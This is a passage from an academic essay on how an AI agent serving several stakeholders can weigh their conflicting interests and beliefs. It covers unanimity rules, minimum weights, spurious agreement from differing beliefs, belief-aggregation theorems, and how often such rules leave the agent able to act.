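Even without the unanimity rule, C could make the agent switch from Y to X under equal weights by claiming a loss of more than 3. But as the set of weightings widens, C can block an action altogether by claiming a smaller loss. To stop Y when the existing queue is the only alternative, C must claim a loss of 12 with equal weights, 4 when e is 0.4, and any loss at all when e is 1. In a group of a thousand where everyone else gains 1, the required claim falls from 999 with equal weights to about 1.5 when e is 0.4.

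Scaling limits the size of a claim but changes how people can gain by lying. Under range scaling, nobody can lose more than 1, so people do best by rating everything they dislike at 0 and everything they like at 1. Under variance scaling, someone who wants to stop one of eighteen orders does best by pretending to be indifferent among the other seventeen. Their loss from that order then counts as about 4.4, compared with 2 for someone who rates half the orders as good and half as bad.

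It would be safer to estimate losses from things other people can check, such as missed deadlines or hours of machine time. Sen gives a separate reason to do this, which is that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want only what they can get, so their reported desires understate what they lack. He argues that we can compare resources, or what people are able to do, instead of mental states. An AI that guarded only against exaggeration would still underestimate the losses of people who ask for too little.

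### Who sets the bounds

If the company that built the agent chose the weightings, it could favour a researcher who paid for a better service. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, look to the law on fiduciaries, such as trustees and company directors, who must act loyally for other people. A fiduciary with several beneficiaries must be impartial but need not treat them equally. Directors may change the weight they give to different shareholders as circumstances change, provided they are not influenced by self-interest or favouritism. Benthall and Shekman add that identifying and ranking the beneficiaries is not a technical question, and that someone has to do it before the technical design begins.

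Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, regard weighing stakeholders as inherently political, because stakeholders differ in power as well as in interests. They want developers to give stakeholders a way to influence the design. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, proposing that all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on the standards an AI follows. But if everyone has to agree on the bounds of the admissible weightings, any stakeholder can hold out when those bounds are set instead of when the AI acts.

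Buchanan and Tullock's theory suggests choosing the rule before people know which decisions it will govern. Hoffer and Niederjohn's participants chose their voting threshold before they saw their ideal points for the round. The laboratory could likewise fix the floor at the start of the year and not let the agent or anyone with a job in the queue change it that night. This works less well if C already knows that C's jobs will always be the smallest, because C then has a reason to demand the widest possible set of weightings from the start. An outsider, such as the head of the laboratory, may have to decide.

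### Who is left out

The choice of stakeholders can matter more than the choice of weightings. Suppose schedule X requires a technician, D, to come in at three in the morning, which leaves D 10 points worse off. If D isn't on the list of stakeholders, everyone on it gains and X passes even when every weighting is admissible. If D is on the list, the mean gain is (6 + 2 + 1 − 10)/4, or −0.25, and X fails even with equal weights. Leaving someone out gives them a weight of zero in every admissible weighting, so agreement among the others can't reveal the mistake.

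Dobbe and his co-authors define stakeholders as everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly, which would include D. A fiduciary owes duties only to its beneficiaries, so an agent acting as a fiduciary for the three researchers might leave D out. The broader definition is safer for people like D. Limiting the ratio between weights removes one objection to it, because adding people whom an action doesn't affect no longer changes the verdict.

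A longer list still can't give everyone a veto over what happens to them. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, the political scientist Douglas Rae argues that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. If D can veto X, A, B and C must live with a queue they all want to change, and none of them can veto keeping it.

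## When stakeholders agree because their beliefs differ

Even if every stakeholder is included and agrees, their agreement may be a poor reason to act. People can want the same action because they expect conflicting results from it, and they can't all be right.

### A bet that both sides want

Suppose an AI manages money for Ann and Bob. Ann thinks an event has a probability of 0.9, and Bob thinks 0.1. The AI could arrange a bet between them that Ann wins if the event happens and Bob wins if it doesn't. The loser pays the winner 10, and each pays a fee of 1. Ann expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7. Bob is just as confident of winning, so he also expects to gain 7. But the 10 only moves from one of them to the other, so together they are certain to lose the 2 they pay in fees.

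An AI that only asked for their consent would place the bet. This is an own-belief test, which requires each person to gain under their own beliefs. Changing the weights doesn't change the result, because any weighted average of 7 and 7 is 7. The bet fails an all-beliefs test, which requires each person to gain under everyone's beliefs.

| Probability of the event | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Value at equal weights |
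|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (Ann's belief) | 7 | −9 | −1 |
| 0.1 (Bob's belief) | −9 | 7 | −1 |

The unanimity rule also applies the same probabilities to everyone within each evaluation. If equal weights are admissible, the rule forbids the bet whatever the belief set, because the bet's value at equal weights is −1 at any probability. The rule could still go wrong if the AI adopted Ann's belief alone and gave her at least 0.6 of the weight. The AI would then place the bet, because its value would be at least 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 9 = 0.6.

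Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. His example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poorer country want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to the old way of life. These expectations can't both be right, so at least one group will be disappointed.

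Mongin argues that a planner needs a reason to rank one option above another and has to find it in the reasons of the people affected. If those people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, their agreement doesn't give the planner a reason to rank it higher. It doesn't give the planner a reason against the bridge either, so an AI that follows the unanimity rule would leave the default in place.

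Agreement is much less troubling when it comes from different tastes than when it comes from different beliefs. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades described by the same equations. In one, a person who likes apples twice as much as bananas trades with someone who has the opposite taste. In the other, two people bet on the price of oil, each giving their own side a probability of two thirds. The bettors can't both be right because they disagree about the same oil price, whereas the fruit traders' tastes don't contradict each other.

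Spurious unanimity is also easy to produce. Suppose Ann prefers one outcome and Bob prefers another, and she thinks some event is likely while he thinks it is unlikely. One plan gives Ann's outcome if the event happens and Bob's if it doesn't. Both will favour this plan over the reverse. Mongin shows that, under the standard axioms, if two people have some opposed tastes, any difference in their beliefs leads to infinitely many such cases.

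People can even agree spuriously on a decision rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe more than two thirds of voters agree with them, so both welcome a two-thirds rule. Similarly, if A, B and C all accept a minimum weight at the start of the year, they may do so because each expects it to hold back the others' jobs rather than its own.

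### An AI that settles bets

Some researchers think that an AI should honour bets that its stakeholders accept only because their beliefs differ. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. But their utilities will add up to 30 whatever the colour, and an even split would have given a total of 40.

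Critch and Russell prove that an AI must settle bets in this way if its policy is to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would raise one person's expected utility without lowering another's, each judged by that person's own beliefs. As the AI observes the world, it must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what it has seen. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27 and splitting it is worth 20, so she gets all of it. Bob's weight is below the laboratory's floor of 0.2 after just one observation, and someone who keeps predicting badly could lose nearly all their influence.

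The paper's argument for this is practical. Two countries that disagree about the future may be more willing to share one powerful AI if each expects to gain from being right, and sharing could avert an arms race. But the paper assumes that the countries know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and it notes that both must remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. The country that loses has an obvious motive to back out. Even if it doesn't, the benefit comes from avoiding the race, and the bet itself may still be wasteful.

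### Which probabilities a planner may use

Harsanyi's theorem fails when people have different beliefs. Mongin explains that if a planner has a single probability distribution and must adopt every preference these people share, their different beliefs lead to a form of dictatorship. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, there is no solution. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar difficulty for planners with more flexible preferences.

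Danan and colleagues ask whether the planner can do better if each person has a belief set and prefers a policy only when every probability distribution in that set favours it, as in Bewley's theory. The planner also has a utility function and a belief set. In their example of a European climate policy, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy at 10 to 50 per cent, and the British government puts it at 40 to 60 per cent.

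Their Theorem 1 requires the planner to adopt every preference that everyone shares. It also assumes that tastes are diverse, in the sense that for each person there are two certain outcomes that matter to that person alone. Then the planner's utility function u₀ and belief set P₀ must satisfy

u₀ = Σᵢ θᵢuᵢ + γ, and P₀ ⊆ the intersection of the sets Pᵢ for which θᵢ > 0,

where the θᵢ are non-negative weights, not all zero, and γ is a constant. The planner may use only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible, which in the climate example means 40 to 50 per cent.

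To see why, suppose the planner also used a probability of 30 per cent. Consider a project that affects only Britain, which gains 2 if warming reaches 4°C and loses 1 otherwise. The project is worth at least 0.2 to Britain at any probability from 40 to 60 per cent, and France is indifferent, so the planner must accept it. But at 30 per cent the project is worth −0.1 to Britain, so the planner would not accept it. The planner can avoid this contradiction only by dropping 30 per cent or giving Britain no weight.

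The published proof is more general. Applying Harsanyi's theorem to certain outcomes gives the weighted sum of utilities. A separation argument then shows that, for each distribution p₀ the planner uses, everyone's belief set contains some pᵢ such that

Σᵢ θᵢ (p₀(s) − pᵢ(s))(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) = 0

for every state s and every pair of outcomes x and y. If only one person cares about the difference between x and y, all the other terms are zero. If that person also has a positive weight, p₀ must equal their pᵢ.

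If the French range were 10 to 30 per cent, the two ranges wouldn't overlap, and the planner would have to ignore one government. For the same reason, a planner who must respect every agreement between Ann and Bob has to ignore one of them. The result also rewards overconfidence. If a third government were certain the figure was 45 per cent and had any weight, it would force that figure on everyone else.

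When people's probability ranges overlap, they won't agree to a bet that is bound to lose them money overall. Suppose Ann allowed any probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and Bob any from 0.1 to 0.5. At their shared probability of 0.5, each would expect to lose 1, so neither would prefer the bet at every probability they allow.

But Theorem 1 can lead a planner to act when some of the people it serves can't decide. Suppose a sea wall would bring each country a gain of 2 if warming reached 4°C and a loss of 1 otherwise, so it is worth building if the probability of 4°C is above a third. France can't decide, because its range includes both 10 per cent and probabilities above a third. The planner would approve the wall, because it can use only probabilities from 40 to 50 per cent.

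Theorem 2 requires the planner to adopt shared preferences only for choices in which everyone has the same tastes over the possible outcomes. It assumes only that there are two certain outcomes, one of which everyone strictly prefers to the other. The planner's utility is again a weighted sum, but each distribution in its belief set must now be a weighted average of distributions that individuals find plausible. In the climate example, the planner may use any probability from 10 to 60 per cent, and could still do so if the French range were 10 to 30 per cent.

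The proof uses choices between two outcomes that everyone ranks alike. Suppose the planner put the chance of warming reaching 4°C at 70 per cent. Everyone would prefer a 65 per cent chance of the better outcome to getting it only if warming reached 4°C, because nobody puts that chance above 60 per cent. The planner would prefer the reverse, so it must drop that figure. Ann and Bob's bet doesn't constrain the planner's estimate in this way, because they want opposite outcomes.

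Theorem 2 sets only an outer limit. Within it, the planner could use the whole range of probabilities and postpone the sea wall, or use a single probability and decide at once, just as it could choose how cautious to be when completing its ranking. Danan and colleagues also show that a planner who must adopt whatever passes the all-beliefs test faces the same limit. The planner can therefore use that test to respect some agreements between people whose tastes differ without having to ignore anyone.

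### Counting reserved judgement

A planner that is limited in which beliefs it may add can still discard beliefs that people hold. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that their Pareto* principle, which might seem to prevent this, has serious problems when people are unsure of the probabilities rather than of their tastes. The principle lets the planner rank one option at least as high as another only if some individual does.

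In their example, Ann and Bob are politicians considering a reform. Both think that state 1 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and that state 2 will occur otherwise. The status quo is worth 0 to each.

| | Reform in state 1 | Reform in state 2 | Expected value if state 1 has probability 0.8 | Expected value if state 1 has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 | 10 | −50 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 | −50 | 10 |
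| Average | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Neither Ann nor Bob can rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, because Ann would gain from the reform if the probability were 0.8 and Bob would gain if it were 0.2. Pareto* therefore forbids the planner to rank the status quo at least as high. But with equal weights, the reform loses 20 in both states. Ann and Bob's shared hesitation is spurious because, although they have the same belief set, each hesitates because of a different probability in it.

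Unequal weights don't solve the problem. If Ann's weight were 0.9 and Bob's 0.1, a reform with stakes nine times as large for Bob would lose 36 in both states, while each of them would still hold some belief that favoured it. Using such cases, Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are diverse, a planner who follows Pareto* can give positive weight to more than one person only if those people all hold the same single probability distribution.

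How badly this affects an AI depends on the rule it follows. Under the unanimity rule, the AI would not carry out the reform anyway. Under maximality with equal weights, the reform is ruled out because the status quo beats it, but adding Pareto* would remove that comparison and might permit the reform.

They avoid the near-dictatorship by applying Pareto* only where tastes agree. Suppose Ann and Bob would both gain 30 from the reform in state 1 and lose 70 in state 2, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of state 1 is above 0.7. Ann's range for that probability is 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, but under Theorem 2 a planner could adopt 0.8 as its only probability and approve it. The weaker principle prevents this by requiring the planner to keep some mixture of every pair of beliefs, one from Ann and one from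 Bob. If Ann's belief is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.3, the planner must keep a probability between those two, at which the reform has an expected loss.

The climate example shows how the requirements differ. The table gives the probabilities the planner may use if both governments have some weight.

| What the planner must respect | France 10–50%, Britain 40–60% | France 10–30%, Britain 40–60% |
|---|---|---|
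| Every shared preference | Only values from 40 to 50% | None |
| Shared preferences where tastes agree | Only values from 10 to 60% | Only values from 10 to 60% |
| The same, plus shared hesitation where tastes agree | Values from 10 to 60%, including all of 40 to 50% | Values from 10 to 60%, including at least one from 30 to 40% |

An AI that follows the last row can't ignore a probability that everyone finds plausible. If the ranges don't overlap, it can settle on one compromise figure, such as 35 per cent, so the requirement doesn't always make it cautious.

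### Two criteria for bets

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about what a pillow was filled with. Each was 90% sure of winning $100 from the other. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were sure to lose $50.

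Their belief-neutral criterion adds up everyone's utilities with fixed weights. It ranks one option above another if the total is at least as high under every mixture of people's beliefs, and higher under at least one. If the weights are equal and utility is measured in money, not betting ranks above betting. The criterion assumes that the planner knows someone's beliefs are distorted. If Stiglitz and Wilson were betting for fun, the fun might be worth $50 to them, and the planner could find out by asking.

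The criterion can't rank every pair of options. Suppose Wilson was 90% sure that the pillow was poisonous, and that discovering this would bring a benefit of $100 and no need to buy a replacement. The two men would then lose $35 in total from the bet under Stiglitz's belief and gain $85 under Wilson's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. A regulator following this advice would let the two men bet, but an AI that had to place the bet itself would not place it.

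Gilboa and colleagues propose a weaker criterion, which they call no-betting. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and if they would all gain under some single probability distribution, even one that nobody holds. Ann gains from her bet with Bob only if the probability is above 0.55, and Bob only if it is below 0.45, so the bet fails. They prove that such a distribution exists exactly when, for every weighting of the people affected, the weighted sum of utilities rises in at least one state. For Ann and Bob's bet, the equally weighted sum falls by 1 in both states.

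The criterion allows trades that share risk. In one example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. Barry puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Agnes thinks the chance of success is 0.9 and Barry thinks it is 0.3, but both gain on average at either figure. If Agnes thought the chance was 0.1 and Barry thought it was 0.9, they would still both want the deal, but at her figure he would lose $400,000 on average.

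In another example, Abigail and Bart have 2 units of money each. They can invest in a project that pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and 4 to each of them in state 3. Abigail is certain that state 1 will occur, and Bart is certain that state 2 will. In the table, utility equals money, and the belief-neutral criterion gives Abigail and Bart equal weight.

| Proposal | Own-belief test | All-beliefs test | Belief-neutral criterion | No-betting criterion |
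|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob's bet | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Company: Agnes 0.9, Barry 0.3 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Company: Agnes 0.1, Barry 0.9 | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Abigail and Bart's project | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The all-beliefs test seems too strict in the third row, because Agnes's doubts block an investment whose risk falls entirely on Barry. The belief-neutral criterion allows the investment because the total gain is still $0.1 million at her figure. The unanimity rule agrees with the belief-neutral criterion if only equal weights are admissible, but becomes as strict as the all-beliefs test if every weighting is.

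The no-betting criterion seems too loose in the last row. It approves the project because both investors would gain if, say, the three states were equally likely, although neither thinks state 3 is possible. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that if people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they may all be wrong. But they accept that adding a state in which everyone enjoys eternal bliss would let a pure bet pass the criterion. This is a serious weakness for an AI that writes its own list of scenarios, because it could almost always think of one in which everybody gains.

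The criterion has a practical advantage over its rivals. To check whether a shared probability distribution could justify a trade, a planner needs to know people's utilities but not their beliefs, so people can't change the answer by lying about their beliefs. The criterion would work best as an extra check on consent, with a list of scenarios that someone other than the AI has approved.

### When the AI knows more than its stakeholders

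An AI can learn from its stakeholders' answers something that none of them knows. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one in twenty is white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it and put it back without telling the other. An AI asks whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both say odd. Each thinks the other's ball is probably black, so each would say odd only after drawing a white ball. The AI can therefore infer that both balls were white, so the number is even and both answers are wrong.

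People with different private information can also agree on a misleading probability. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls this complementary ignorance, a term taken from Mongin and Pivato. Suppose one of the laboratory's three machines is faulty. A has tested the first and B the second, and both machines work. Each gives the third machine an even chance of being the faulty one, but anyone who knows both results can be certain that it is. Every mixture of their beliefs also gives a probability of one half, so Theorem 2 would forbid an AI whose only stakeholders were A and B to use the correct probability, 1.

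In these cases, the AI can tell A and B about each other's tests instead of overruling them, and they will change their minds. Mongin notes that the urn problem also disappears once each person hears the other's answer.

More information can undermine an agreement even when everyone has the probabilities right. Suppose a policy will give one of two people a utility of 10 and the other nothing, with even odds, while an alternative gives each of them 4. Both prefer the policy, because they expect 5 from it. A planner who gives priority to the worst-off would choose the alternative after learning who would lose, whichever person it was. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against following everyone's expected gains in such cases. Their argument won't persuade someone who only adds up utilities, since the policy's total is 10 and the alternative's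 is 8. But if an AI can already identify the loser, it shouldn't rely on consent that the person gave without knowing they would lose.

The right choice is harder to identify when stakeholders have heard the AI's evidence and still disagree. In the laboratory, schedule Y is good for C only if the night's jobs run on time. Suppose C puts the chance of that at 0.1, while the agent estimates 0.5 from its records. At C's probability, Y is worth −0.12 when C has the most weight. If the belief set includes C's belief, the agent therefore can't choose Y, even though Y would be worth at least 1.8 at the agent's estimate.

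C has good reason to insist that C's losses count, but less reason to claim to be right about the timing. But C may know something the records don't show, such as a plan to submit an unusually long job tonight. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes this point about medicine. A planner sees only public information, while a woman judging her own risk of breast cancer may know relevant facts that the guidelines for preventive treatment leave out.

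The AI can safely let its own belief block an action, because adding a belief to the set only makes the unanimity rule stricter. If the AI expects the jobs to overrun when A, B and C all expect them to finish on time, it can defer. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses a similar case, in which a decision maker is more pessimistic than every expert, and finds less reason for such pessimism when the experts are very knowledgeable or represent a wide enough range of opinion.

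Removing a stakeholder's belief is riskier, because it can permit an action that the person has good reason to oppose. Brunnermeier and colleagues would let a planner exclude a belief it knows to be wrong, but a mistaken AI may be as confident as a correct one. The agent should therefore show C the records and ask what they leave out. If C still says 0.1, the head of the laboratory can decide whether that figure stays in the belief set. C's belief would then delay schedule Y without giving C a permanent veto.

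## How often the rule leaves the AI unable to act

C's doubts about one night's jobs were enough to stop schedule Y. In a group of thousands, somebody will nearly always expect to lose from an action, so the unanimity rule might allow an AI to do almost nothing. The important measure is the rule's coverage, the share of decisions in which the AI can act without deferring. Simple assumptions about people's gains give a rough estimate of coverage, and researchers have measured it in several systems that also act only on agreement.

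### Coverage as the group grows

Suppose each stakeholder has a 0.9 probability of gaining from an action, independently of the others, and otherwise loses. If every weighting is admissible, each stakeholder has a veto, so the AI can act only if nobody loses. With n stakeholders, the probability of that is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.73 for three people, 0.35 for ten and 0.005 for fifty.

A minimum weight changes the result completely. An action's worst value is then an average of the mean gain and the smallest gain, in which the smallest counts for e, the spare share of the weight. Suppose the gains of 1,000 stakeholders follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The smallest of 1,000 such gains is on average about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so

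worst value ≈ (1 − e)m + e(m − 3.24s) = m − 3.24es.

With e at 0.1, the action typically passes if the mean gain exceeds about 0.32 standard deviations. At that threshold, about 37% of stakeholders lose from the action.

The table gives the mean gain, in standard deviations, that an action needs for a roughly even chance of passing. The share of people who would lose is in brackets.

| Stakeholders | e = 0.1 | e = 0.4 | e = 1 (every weighting) |
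|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 (44%) | 0.62 (27%) | 1.54 (6%) |
| 50 | 0.22 (41%) | 0.90 (18%) | 2.25 (1%) |
| 1,000 | 0.32 (37%) | 1.30 (10%) | 3.24 (under 0.1%) |

If 90% of people gain, the mean gain is about 1.28 standard deviations. In a group of 1,000, such an action would pass easily at e = 0.1, have a roughly even chance at 0.4, and have practically no chance if every weighting were admissible. The width of the set therefore matters much more than the size of the group. But a narrow set has high coverage because it lets the AI act against the interests of many people. At e = 0.1, more than a third may lose, so someone who defends the rule because it protects each person can't use that case to answer the charge of paralysis.

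The normal distribution also makes very large losses rare. The Laplace distribution produces more extreme values. Under it, the smallest of 1,000 gains is about 4.8 standard deviations below the mean, and the mean gain needed at e = 0.1 rises from 0.32 to 0.48 standard deviations. At e = 0.1, a single person's loss blocks the action if it is more than nine times the mean gain, even if the other 999 people all gain.

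Limiting the ratio between any two weights to three to one avoids this sensitivity to the unluckiest person. The worst weighting then counts each person who loses three times as heavily as each person who gains, so an action passes if the total gains are more than three times the total losses. If gains are normally distributed, the mean gain must be at least about 0.44 standard deviations in any large group, whether it has a thousand members or a million.

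### Shared interests and longer menus

People's gains are rarely independent. If fifty stakeholders belong to five groups whose members always gain or lose together, the chance that everyone gains rises from 0.005 to 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Shared interests also help when there is a minimum weight, because the formula's penalty comes only from differences between people's gains. If the correlation between any two people's gains is 0.75, those differences have half the original standard deviation, and the mean gain needed at e = 0.1 falls from 0.32 to 0.16.

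Conflicting interests have the opposite effect. If A, B and C already use all the machine time and each cares only about their own share, any reallocation takes time from someone. The rule then permits no reallocation if every weighting is admissible.

An AI can also raise its coverage by looking for more actions. If each of k actions passes independently with probability p, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With ten stakeholders and five actions, this probability is 0.88. With fifty stakeholders and a hundred actions it is 0.40, and reaching 0.90 would take 446 actions. An AI may be able to draft 446 schedules in a few seconds, but they won't be independent. For example, if C's job is first in the existing queue, most of the alternatives will probably make C worse off.

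Having more options makes the AI less likely to be able to act under the stricter reading of the rule, which requires the action to be the best option under every admissible evaluation. Suppose there are five options, including the default, and each person ranks them at random. If every weighting is admissible, the AI can act only if everyone ranks the same new option first. The chance that three people share any first choice is 1 in 25, and for ten people it is about 1 in 2 million. In a large group with varied interests, an AI using this reading would almost always defer.

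### How many options nothing else beats

Maximality permits every undominated option. When every weighting is admissible, an option is undominated if no other option is better for every stakeholder. Mathematicians have studied how many options are undominated when the options are random.

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the standard result. With N options and n stakeholders, the average number of undominated options is approximately

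(log N)ⁿ⁻¹ / (n − 1)!

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that every stakeholder's utility for every option is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, so there are no ties. The distribution can have any shape, and can differ from one stakeholder to another, because only the order of the options matters. The approximation holds for a fixed number of stakeholders as the number of options becomes very large. For smaller menus, the exact average is N times the probability that none of the other N − 1 options beats a given one.

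| Stakeholders | Average number of undominated options out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

The number of undominated options rises quickly with the number of stakeholders because each new stakeholder halves the chance that one random option beats another. For n stakeholders that chance is 2⁻ⁿ, as Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) note in *From Gaussian to stable and back*. A menu of N options has N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected number in which the first option beats the second is N(N − 1)2⁻ⁿ. With 100 options and 20 stakeholders this is about 0.009, so the chance that any option beats any other is less than 1%. Ilienko and Jin prove that the threshold is about 2.885 log N stakeholders. Well above it, every option is almost certainly undominated. The threshold is about 13 stakeholders for 100 options and only 40 for a million.

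With many independent stakeholders and every weighting admissible, maximality therefore forbids almost nothing. Mogensen reached a similar conclusion about charities, based on disagreement between probability distributions. The unanimity rule has a different problem. If ten people each gain from each of 100 options with probability 0.9, an average of about 35 options beat the default under every weighting, but about 94 of the 100 are undominated. The choice would then depend almost entirely on the second rule that chooses among the permitted actions.

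Real options differ in overall quality, which makes more of them comparable. If everyone ranked the options in the same order, only one would be undominated. Giving each stakeholder a minimum weight also makes more options comparable. With 1,000 stakeholders, e at 0.1, and gains that are normally distributed and independent across options, one option typically beats another if its mean gain is about 0.46 standard deviations higher.

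### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

These estimates depend on invented gains. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study a similar rule for classifiers, which are programs that put cases into categories. They assume that one classifier in a known set is always right. The system sees correctly labelled examples and discards every classifier that gets one wrong. It then labels a new case if all the remaining classifiers agree, and otherwise gives no answer. It never makes a mistake, because the perfect classifier is always among those that remain.

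They also prove that no other rule with this guarantee can answer more cases. Suppose another rule answers a case on which two remaining classifiers disagree. Either classifier could be the perfect one, so whichever answer the rule gives might be wrong. The same argument applies to an AI's decisions. If an admissible evaluation that might be correct ranks an action below the default, no rule that takes the action is guaranteed to do at least as well as the default. Apart from ties, the unanimity rule therefore has the highest coverage of any rule with this guarantee for a given admissible set.

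For a finite set of F classifiers and m random examples, coverage is at least

1 − (F ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

with probability 1 − δ, provided there are at least F possible cases. With 100 classifiers and δ at 0.05, this guarantees that the system can answer 93% of cases after 1,000 examples but only 28% after 100. These are theoretical lower limits rather than measured rates, and coverage may be much higher.

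Coverage can also be zero when the set is infinite. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the cases lie on two curves that bulge towards each other, and each classifier is a straight line between them. The remaining classifiers all agree only inside the polygons formed by joining the examples on each curve. A new case on a curve almost never falls inside a polygon, so the system almost never answers, however many examples it has been trained on. When the cases come from a mixture of bell curves instead, coverage approaches 100% as the examples accumulate. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) extended the approach to sets with no perfect classifier. Their strategy matches the best classifier in the set, but is so hard to compute that they had to approximate it.

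An infinite set of weightings doesn't cause this particular problem if it has finitely many corners. The larger difference is that data can raise coverage by shrinking the belief set, while the set of weightings stays as wide as the researchers made it. A labelled example can show that a classifier is wrong, and the night's records can do the same for a forecast of running times. No such record can show that A's interests deserve a weight of 0.3 rather than 0.4.

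In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) tested the idea on a real task, turning English questions about American geography into database queries. Their system considers every way of matching words to parts of a query that fits its training examples, and answers only if they all give the same result. It can still handle new questions. For example, if it has seen "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by subtracting the first from the second and adding the third.

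The system avoids checking infinitely many mappings by picking two at random in a suitable way. If those two agree on a question, then with probability 1 all the others agree too. After training on 600 questions, the system was tested on 280 and recovered 70% of the query parts and 59% of the complete queries, with no errors. The best systems of the time got about 91% of queries right but could not identify the wrong ones.

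The model made no errors in about 165 complete queries, but its true error rate could still be nearly 2%. The proof of perfect precision doesn't strictly apply, because real questions break some of the model's assumptions. Allowing for more mistakes in the training data left precision at 100% but reduced the number of answers. Similarly, an AI that allows for mistakes in people's reported gains would be able to act in fewer cases.

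The system reached the same coverage with half as many examples when it requested only those it couldn't work out from earlier ones. An agent in the laboratory could likewise ask C about the one loss blocking Y instead of questioning everyone about every schedule.

### Asking a person when models disagree

A system can also ask for help when it can't answer. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while another gives them 0.5 each. The program takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

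Their toy example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The program started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

That is only 1.5% of the steps, but in most steps no client wants a recommendation and all the models agree on doing nothing. Clients make requests in three eighths of the steps on average, or about 12,300 times per run, so the program asked for help with about 4% of requests.

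Cohen and colleagues also prove that the chance of asking falls towards zero over time, but their formal limit on the amount of asking is far too loose to predict the 487 queries. They assume in both the proof and the toy example that the set includes a correct model of the demonstrator, which they accept is unrealistic in many settings.

The low query rate is encouraging for an AI that is unsure what one person would do, but it is weaker evidence when several people's interests conflict. If the laboratory's agent asked the head to settle every disagreement and discarded any weighting that didn't fit the answers, it would defer less and less because it would be learning to copy the head's own weighting. It would then act more often by giving up the set of weightings on which the rule depends.

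### Agreement between generative models

Systems that generate text or images can look for agreement between models when nobody knows which of them are safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for k models, of which at least s are safe. In each round, the method picks a model at random and has it produce a candidate output. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to

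(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

Suppose three models, two of them safe, assign a candidate probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. The method divides the average of the two lowest probabilities by the average of all three, so it accepts the candidate with probability 0.015/0.11, or about 14%. An output to which only one model assigns a high probability is suspicious, because that model may have been trained to produce it. If the method accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

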